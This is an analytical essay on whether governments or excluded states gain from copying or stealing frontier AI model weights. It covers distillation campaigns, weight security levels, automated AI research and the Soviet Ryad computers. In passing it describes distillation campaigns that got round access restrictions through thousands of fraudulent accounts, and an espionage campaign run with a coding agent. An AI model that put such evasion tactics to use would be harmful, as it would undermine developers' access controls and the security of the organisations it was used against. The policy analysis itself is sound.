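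Woodward and Rogoyski find this fallback more capable than most people assume but also politically riskier. Washington may object if an ally relies on Chinese models, and the ally cannot be sure that Chinese firms will keep publishing their best work.

At the G7 summit in June, days after the directive, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, reportedly argued for an American-led coalition on AI rules, chips and access to models. But in October Conner was still asking whether the unpublished framework prevents firms from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch, but the British government cannot yet tell from any published rule whether it will be able to do the same with the next model.

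## How does the bargain change for states that copy models without permission?

A government that buys from an AI firm has a reason not to take the firm's weights, because it also wants the firm's next model, but a state that the firm already refuses to supply does not. If that state can copy each new model, it loses little when the old copy goes out of date within months. The copying that firms and governments documented in 2026 was mostly distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation gives the copier only part of a model's ability, and experts disagree about how large that part is.

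### What an excluded state has to lose

In the earlier six-month example, a month's use of the best model was worth 1. A government gained 1.5 by taking a copy but lost 10 when the firm stopped supplying that government. An excluded state gains the same 1.5 and loses nothing, because it can go back to the free model it relied on before the theft.

A gain of 1.5 is modest for a major intelligence operation, but the state can steal again. If it takes the latest model every six months, the thefts together are worth

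1.5 / (1 − 0.98^6)

or about 13. If it could copy every new model on release day, it would gain 25. The short life of each copy still limits what one theft is worth, but no longer limits the total.

The firm can restore some of that limit by detecting thefts. Suppose that after each theft, the firm has an even chance of discovering how the thief got in and closing that route for good. The expected total then falls from 13 to less than 3. The firm cannot get the stolen file back, but the file loses most of its advantage within months.

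Other states can also retaliate against a state that copies models. A country that already refuses to sell that state its models and chips cannot withhold them as a new penalty, but it can still impose sanctions or bring criminal charges. The copying state may respond in kind. In September 2026, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

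Selling some access to an excluded state would give it something to lose. In the example, a paying customer is 0.2 a month better off than a user of the free model, or 10 in total. That is more than the value of one theft but less than the 13 from stealing every six months. Access might therefore deter a state that expected to steal successfully only once, but not one confident of doing so repeatedly. Selling access would also make distillation easier and give a rival's army a better model, which is usually what the refusal to sell was meant to prevent.

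### How well firms protect their weights

In 2024 RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack a firm's weights, and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by leading state hacking agencies
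- SL5: the same agencies when the firm is a top priority

The top two levels matter most in the bargain with excluded states, because a firm at SL3 might keep out almost every criminal and still lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service.

The firms' security levels are not public, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025 to stop organised criminals, but did not claim it could stop a state that specifically targeted the firm. Firms may have improved their defences since then, and they have good reasons not to describe them in detail.

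The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed model thefts up to December 2025, but this does not settle the matter either, because a firm might not notice a skilled theft or might not announce it.

People with permission to hold weights have leaked them. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French firm Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Every extra copy is another place from which weights can be leaked or stolen, so a government that insists on its own copy makes theft by other governments somewhat easier.

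A foreign intelligence service may prefer to steal know-how, which keeps its value longer than any one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to attack it and note that a thief can pick up some insights from a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

A state that steals a model also needs chips to run it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing because of export controls. China has enough chips to run a stolen model for its intelligence services, but a smaller state under similar controls might struggle to serve more than a few users.

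### The distillation campaigns

A developer that distils a stronger model trains its own model to imitate some of the stronger one's behaviour, and has to train it again when a better model comes out.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) provides the clearest evidence of this renewal. The company says it caught the Chinese developer MiniMax distilling Claude while MiniMax was still training its own model. When Anthropic then released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

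Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it could not threaten these developers with the loss of a contract. It could close their accounts, but they opened others. In February it accused three firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives much higher figures and names seven firms in all.

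| Developer | First accusation | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | – |
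| SenseTime | – | no figure | – |

These are minimum figures from the company that says it is the victim. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank study from October, says that nobody has independently verified the earlier figures. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their models' work. It believes they saved at least some of these exchanges for training. One user, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, so the practice also exposed Chinese secrets to an American company.

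OpenAI made similar complaints. According to Just Security, it told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. On 30 September it accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

#### Whether the Chinese state was involved

All the accused are companies. In a joint advisory published in September, three American agencies concluded that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they did not accuse it of ordering them (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026).

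The Chinese state could benefit from distillation by Chinese companies without taking part in it. SCSP found documented state use of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, and Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes distillation research by authors with ties to the military and the defence industry. Retaliation is also harder when a company does the copying, because the United States can punish the company but Beijing can deny responsibility. Existing American export controls also do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, according to *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

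#### The replies

Critics of the accusations argue that distillation is ordinary practice and that American firms want to hold back competitors. A former head of research at SenseTime's institute told the state-owned *Global Times* that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for controls on chip exports to China, but Anthropic's interest in that policy does not show that its account of the traffic is wrong.

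In the sharpest dispute, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot in July of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes experts who called the accusation reckless and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

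The employee left out the three days in June when Fable was on sale before the export directive. Moonshot could also have used Fable's answers late in K3's training rather than throughout. Still, Moonshot had little time to gain much from Fable.

The three agencies nevertheless say that Moonshot took "significant" Fable data to train K3. In a report the same month, Anthropic said the campaigns it attributed to Chinese firms targeted its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai. The agencies may have secret evidence, but at least one claim in their advisory is puzzling: it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out.

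### How much ability distillation transfers

In small experiments, how much a model gains from training on other models' outputs depends heavily on the task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open-weight model, with three billion parameters, on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on school-level maths problems rose from under 1 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, though such a low starting score suggests that part of the gain came from learning how to set out an answer. On harder competition problems it reached only 12 to 16 per cent, compared with 11 per cent after training on questions and final answers alone.

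Larger models learn more from another model's outputs than smaller ones do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller "student" models trained on its outputs. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. On a mathematics test, the largest student came within three points of R1.

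Epoch AI concludes, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation could let a developer use several times less computing power to match a model. It doubts that this would make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, and Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Sceptics say that distillation matters less than it used to because training methods have changed. A developer can use another model's answers as examples at the start of post-training, but much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that another model's answers are of little use at that stage. DeepSeek's R1 work showed that a model could learn to reason without such examples, though less efficiently. Beren adds that American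 firms pay human experts to write examples and that Chinese firms could do the same at greater cost. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation, so he has both experience of the practice and an interest in defending it.

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, takes a middle position. His February article in Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. But he estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model. The examples used for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion. By the summer, DeepSeek's reported total was 80 times larger, so his reason for dismissing its campaign no longer applied.

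Lambert later wrote in *How distillation is used today* that training on another model's answers helps most when a developer enters a new field, and that much work remains afterward. He thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. He also reports that the most capable model is often not the best teacher.

Anthropic disagrees about how far the benefits spread, saying its own research shows that distilling general reasoning can make a model better at hacking or biology even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, a firm cannot keep a dangerous ability from being copied just by blocking questions about it. Anthropic also says its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy, whereas a government that takes the weights also gets the trained-in refusals.

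Z.ai's experience suggests that blocking questions still helps prevent copying. Anthropic reports that Z.ai tried to distil Fable's hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to two models it considered less protected. Yet according to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which is not open to the public. Z.ai therefore seems to have come close to Mythos about five months after Anthropic announced it, without copying it, though it may have drawn on other American models.

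Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, discusses an earlier model, GLM-5.1, and responds to an April White House memorandum which said that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic argues that this is no longer consistently true, because a distilled model can outperform the original if its developer adds enough training of its own. "Copy" is then a poor description of the model.

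SCSP admits that benchmarks cannot separate what Chinese firms learned by distillation from what they achieved themselves. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development goes well beyond this evidence. It seems more likely that distillation saves Chinese firms money and some time. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that ending distillation would set them back temporarily, and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with their own data.

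Even a small saving of time could be worth more to a state than stealing a model's weights. If distillation cut the lag in the six-month example to five months and kept it there, the free model would be worth 0.56 to the state each month instead of 0.5. The gain would add up to about 3, twice the value of stealing the weights once.

### How free models reduce the value of theft

A stolen model is worth only what it adds to the best free one. If free models trailed by three months instead of six, a theft every six months would be worth about 5 instead of 13. A state that can download something nearly as good has less reason to risk an operation that might fail or provoke retaliation.

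Publishing weights helps every excluded state at once, including those that could never steal from a frontier firm. Russia or Iran can download the same Chinese weights as anyone else. They can also distil from an open-weight model on their own machines, where no firm can cut off their access.

But intelligence agencies are the most capable thieves, and they want the abilities in which free models are weakest. Kimi K3, for instance, could not complete browser attacks that the best closed models often could. An agency that wants to break into well-defended computers would still gain from stealing a frontier model, even if K3 is good enough for writing reports.

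The free models might also fall further behind. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba seemed to be moving towards closed releases. Measures against distillation could widen the gap too, if Chinese developers depend on it as much as the American agencies believe. With a lag of eight months instead of six, one theft would be worth about 2.3. A firm that blocks distillation may need to protect its weights better, because it has made them more valuable to steal.

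### The Soviet copies of IBM computers

The Soviet Union also spent decades copying a technology that its makers kept improving. In 1964 IBM introduced the System/360, a family of mainframe computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, explains that the best Soviet machine, the BESM-6, had approached Western standards but not passed them. Planners decided to copy the System/360, a proven design that suited mass production. They hoped to have 35,000 of the copies, called Ryad ("series"), running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980.

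The Soviet Union announced the project in 1967. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined in 1969, and the final decision to follow IBM apparently came that year, according to the CIA. TechRadar's *Secrets of Communist computing* says that plans and pieces of hardware reached Moscow secretly from the West, with some help from the KGB.

Copying IBM's design gave Moscow a large stock of existing software, which was one of the main reasons for choosing that design. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a secret assessment from the 1970s, says that Moscow also hoped to save time and money. But the software still took work. *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)*, a participant's account on the Russian Virtual Computer Museum site, recalls that the experienced staff could not cover everything, and credits a large intake of young graduates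 with making IBM's programs usable.

Copying the hardware was much slower. The CIA judged the programme at least three years late and expected large-scale production to take several more years. The first machines appeared in 1972, eight years after IBM announced the System/360 and two years after it announced the successor, the System/370. The Soviet bloc then copied the System/370, and its versions came out in the late 1970s. By this rough measure, the lag stayed at about seven or eight years. The bloc built more than 15,000 Ryad machines by the end of the 1990s, less than half the number it had wanted by 1980.

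Historians and former participants still dispute whether the decision was a mistake. *RYAD*, a critical account, calls it a tremendous blow to Soviet designers, who had to abandon their own lines and try to catch up with IBM's using components that were years behind. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum defends the choice, arguing that Soviet engineers already knew nearly all the ideas in the System/360. It also argues that they had to adopt IBM's eight-bit byte, the unit in which its machines handled data, to exchange information with the computers that dominated the world market.

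Both sides have to guess what Soviet designers would have achieved on their own. The BESM-6 suggests that they could design a good computer, but not that Soviet industry could have made thousands of them with compatible software. Poor components would have held back a domestic design too.

Stolen weights would resemble the IBM software more than the hardware, because a copy works as soon as the thief has suitable machines. A state that stole them would avoid most of the eight-year delay, but a shortage of advanced chips could hold it back, much as poor components held back the Soviet bloc.

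Chinese developers have also kept designing their own models. MiniMax and Z.ai use far more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they were only copying. If American firms blocked distillation of their models, these developers would lose a useful source of training data but would still know how to build the next model.

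## When would old weights keep their value?

Taking a copy of a model is usually not worthwhile because newer models soon overtake it. This argument is weaker if an old model is already good enough for an important job or can help build its own replacement. It is also weaker if better models stop appearing or never go on sale. Most of these changes would have to be large before a patient government did better by taking a copy than by buying.

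The earlier six-month example gives a rough sense of scale. If the government takes a copy, it gains 1.5 and loses 10 in supply, where 1 is the value of using the best model for a month.

### Abilities that stay useful

An attack on a software flaw works until someone fixes the flaw, however good later models become. A model that can find and exploit such flaws may therefore have crossed a threshold beyond which newer models matter less. foxphilip argues in *5 Takes on Mythos* that Anthropic's Mythos shows "a dangerous threshold effect".

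Models much weaker than Mythos have already been used for espionage. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used a commercial coding agent against about 30 organisations and broke into a few. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Such campaigns rely on basic security mistakes, so the same model could presumably still break into networks whose owners keep making those mistakes.

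Suppose a government wants a model only for a job like this, and free models will need six months to become good enough for it. Until then, a copy is worth the full 1 a month and a free model is worth nothing, so the copy gains the government 5.7 after discounting. By not buying, the government gives up only 4.0, because it will not need the firm once free models can do the job. Taking the copy therefore leaves it 1.7 better off, which equals six months of fees. If a court awarded the firm its usual price, that advantage would disappear. If the government also wanted the model for ordinary work, taking a copy would leave it better off only if the threshold job made up more than about five sixths of the model's value.

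Defenders improve too, which shortens the time any particular attack keeps working. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks with the partners in Project Glasswing. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

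But fixing these flaws is slow. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 flaws in Anthropic's public record, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, the record had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These figures probably make defenders look slower than they are. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the record covers only open-source software, so it omits fixes that Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own products. Some findings may also not be real vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

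An agency that keeps a flaw secret also risks someone else finding it. Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, will publish a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not anyone has fixed it, and plans to cut the wait to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). Publication may help other attackers for a while, but it ends the agency's exclusive use of the flaw.

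Rival models can cross the same threshold quickly. In June the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at building attacks but was less sure about finding flaws. It also noted the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believe anyone can confine such abilities to well-meaning users.

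Against well-defended targets, an old model quickly falls behind. By February 2026, UK AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newest models had improved faster than that. If abilities double every 4.7 months, the best new model is nearly six times as capable at cyber tasks as the best model from a year earlier.

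So an old copy keeps its value mainly against neglected systems, and free models can attack many of those too. The threshold argument would look stronger if last year's closed models could still break into this year's fully updated software while free models failed. Evaluators could test this by rerunning old models on new versions of the same programs.

### Work that tolerates an old model

Much government work does not need the newest model. Woodward and Rogoyski give the cyber defence examples of sorting system logs, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first. They call a model that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity", because it can do this work but cannot match the best attackers.

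In the calculation, such uses lengthen the half-life, which keeps a copy useful for longer but also makes free models more useful. If the half-life is 60 months and free models still trail by six months, a free model is worth 0.93 a month. The copy then gains the government only about 0.2, and even buying the firm's model at 0.3 isn't worth the money. The gain was much larger in the earlier example with a 60-month half-life because free models also took 60 months to catch up.

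The need to approve replacements can make an old copy more valuable than this suggests. Officials must test and clear a free model before it can replace the firm's model on a classified network. If that takes six months, a government that keeps running the firm's installed model through a dispute gets about 5.5 months' worth of use it would otherwise go without. The Pentagon gave itself roughly six months to remove Claude.

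A government can get the same continuity more easily by contract. The firm could agree to let it keep running the installed model under the existing rules for a year after the relationship ends. The firm would lose little, since most of its other customers would have moved to newer models by the end of that year.

Little published evidence shows how long defence agencies are content to keep a model. Hegseth's goal of adopting new models within 30 days suggests at least some officials don't want old ones. A better test is what agencies do when a firm retires a model they have installed. If they keep running it for years and decline free upgrades, they tolerate old weights. But then they should also be willing to use free models.

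### Weights that help to make new weights

jhallard observes that a better coding model helps a firm build its next model, whereas better steel does not help a mill make better steel. jhallard mentions reports that staff at xAI used Claude for programming until Anthropic, a competitor, cut them off. A state that seizes a model capable of AI research can use it to develop a successor, so the copy need not fall behind.

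#### How much research models do

AI already does a substantial part of this work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

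METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR found no shortage of data or computing power holding the company back. It cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, and that AI by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

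The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then brought its predictions forward, mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their predictions could easily shift again, because three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up they now infer from the report.

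#### What a copy could do alone

Suppose a state uses its copy to make new models at half the pace of the frontier, while free models stay six months behind the frontier. The copy and its successors then beat free models for a year instead of six months, but the gain rises only from 1.5 to 2.7. The state has to maintain at least nine tenths of the frontier's pace to gain about as much as it loses.

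The state could do that only with a very large number of chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that if AI starts building its own successors, the supply of computing power will largely set the pace of progress. If that pace rose in direct proportion to computing power, the state would need nine tenths as much computing power as the firm uses for research. The relationship is probably less strict, but the firm would still have the same model and its own chips.

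The state would also bear the cost alone, whereas a firm spreads its research spending over all its customers. Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter of 2026 was about a hundred times the most it could have earned in a year from its Pentagon agreement.

A research model still benefits from people who know which experiments to run. Anthropic compared Claude's suggestions with its researchers' decisions. When the researcher had taken a poor path, Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time. In another test, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. A government with the weights but no good researchers would lack that judgement.

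Know-how outside the weights seems to matter too. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that this evidence "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has other reasons for secrecy, but it would have less need to hide its methods if a strong model were all that other developers needed to make fast progress.

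Faster research can even make a copy worth less. If the frontier moves twice as fast and a model's value follows its ability, the half-life in the example falls from six months to three. Free models that stay equally far behind in ability then trail by three months, and the gain from one copy drops to about 0.9, so a state that cannot keep up loses more from automated research than it gains.

#### How automation weakens resistance

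The American government may not need to do its own research, because it can try to take each new model from the firm. The main deterrent is the risk that unhappy researchers will slow the firm down. Automation reduces that risk, as jhallard notes, and so pushes the loss of 10 towards zero.

For a home government, this probably matters more than the copy's ability to do research. It needs only enough automation to make the remaining staff replaceable. jhallard admits this may not happen, since the last 50 people at a firm could be the ones whose judgement no model can match. For a foreign state that can take a model only once, the copy's research ability matters more, so chips are the main limit.

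One sign of the change would be a firm losing several senior researchers and still releasing its next model on time. Another would be a developer with few experienced staff reaching the frontier with someone else's model. Neither has clearly happened. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models Anthropic had in July had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

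### If the frontier slows down

A copy loses value more slowly if new models arrive less often. Suppose every developer in the example, including those that publish their weights, stops improving its models for a year. During that year the copy stays level with the best model on sale, and free models stay six months behind. The gain from taking the copy rises from 1.5 to about 6.6, which is still less than the loss of 10. The gain would equal the loss if the pause lasted about two years.

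If only the leading American firms paused, free models would catch up with theirs in six months. The government would soon have no reason to buy the firm's models, so it would lose only about 0.4 by giving them up, and it would gain about 1.9 from the copy. A government might then take a copy, though it would not gain much.

Leading developers are discussing a slowdown. Amodei called for one in September. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits on models that each firm would not pass until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. He suggested pretraining loss as one measure, which shows how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the discussion on Anthropic's behalf but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not measure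 what a model learns in reinforcement learning, so models could keep improving without breaching the limit.

A long pause looks unlikely at present. Anthropic itself says that a pause would require well-resourced firms in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another, and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. METR also found that Anthropic was speeding up during the weeks when Amodei made his appeal.

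Progress might also stall because researchers run out of ideas, power or chips. Anthropic considers this possible but unlikely, since every ability it can measure is still improving. In a stall, new models would take the lead less often and make smaller gains on private tests. After a deliberate pause or a stall, firms would need to guard their existing weights more carefully, because a stolen copy would stay useful for longer.

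### If the best models stay inside the firms

Firms have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone give only weak evidence of faster progress, but that the acceleration is clear once internal models are included. Taking an unreleased model would give a government something no other customer could buy.

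For the six-month example, the table shows the gain from copying a model that is ahead of everything on sale. The loss stays at 10 because the firm would otherwise have sold the government only released models.

| Lead over the best model on sale | Gain from copy |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 |
| 2 months | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 7.3 |
| 8 months | 10.7 |

Fable went on general sale about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model of the same class. A two-month lead nearly doubles the value of a copy but does not make taking one worthwhile. Taking a copy would become worthwhile if firms kept their best models to themselves for eight months or more. They might do so because they feared misuse, or because a model was worth more to them for doing research than as a product. The government would also lose less by breaking with the firm, since the firm would be selling it weaker models.

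Having other suppliers would also protect the government less. The Pentagon could replace Claude because OpenAI sold a comparable model, but it could not replace an unreleased model that way if every firm kept its best work private.

An unreleased model is harder for a government to obtain legally, because the firm can argue that it does not sell what the government is ordering. The model may also be unfinished. A state that stole one would still be unable to do as much with it as the firm does, because firms run their models on vastly more computing power than ordinary users can afford.

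Outsiders could track this change if firms published each model's release date and the date staff first used it. Evaluators with inside access, such as METR, could check those dates. If the gap grew from two months towards eight, that would be a warning that unreleased weights had become a much more attractive target.

### If free models stop appearing

Chinese developers may stop publishing their best weights, or governments may stop them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, China could restrict future releases if someone used Chinese models against Chinese interests. In July 2026, the United States was also reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. The Little Tech Association objected on behalf of 179 founders and companies, and two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement defending open weights.

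A ban could not easily remove copies people already have. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that American controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s as knowledge of it spread through academic papers and free software. They advise governments to keep the open weights they have lawfully obtained and the means to run them. But a new frontier model costs far more to make than an encryption program, so a few decisions in Beijing or at Chinese firms could end the supply of better open models.

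If no new free models came out, the last one would fall further behind every month. In the six-month example, a copy of the firm's model would then gain the government 3.9 instead of 1.5, because it would stay ahead of the free model indefinitely. The government's loss from a break would grow much more, from 10 to 31, because it would have no improving substitute. The firm could charge up to 0.84 a month, instead of 0.47, before the government would do better by taking the weights.

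The end of free releases would therefore strengthen the firm's bargaining position, even though it would make old weights more valuable. This assumes that the government has no other supplier and that the firm can refuse it. States excluded from access would have more reason to steal the weights.

The lag might later shorten again. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own satellite navigation systems when the United States kept the power to deny others access to GPS. Countries that lost access to Chinese weights might jointly fund an open model, though they would need years and a lot of computing power to catch up. The first sign that they were losing access would be Moonshot AI or Z.ai releasing a new flagship model without its weights.
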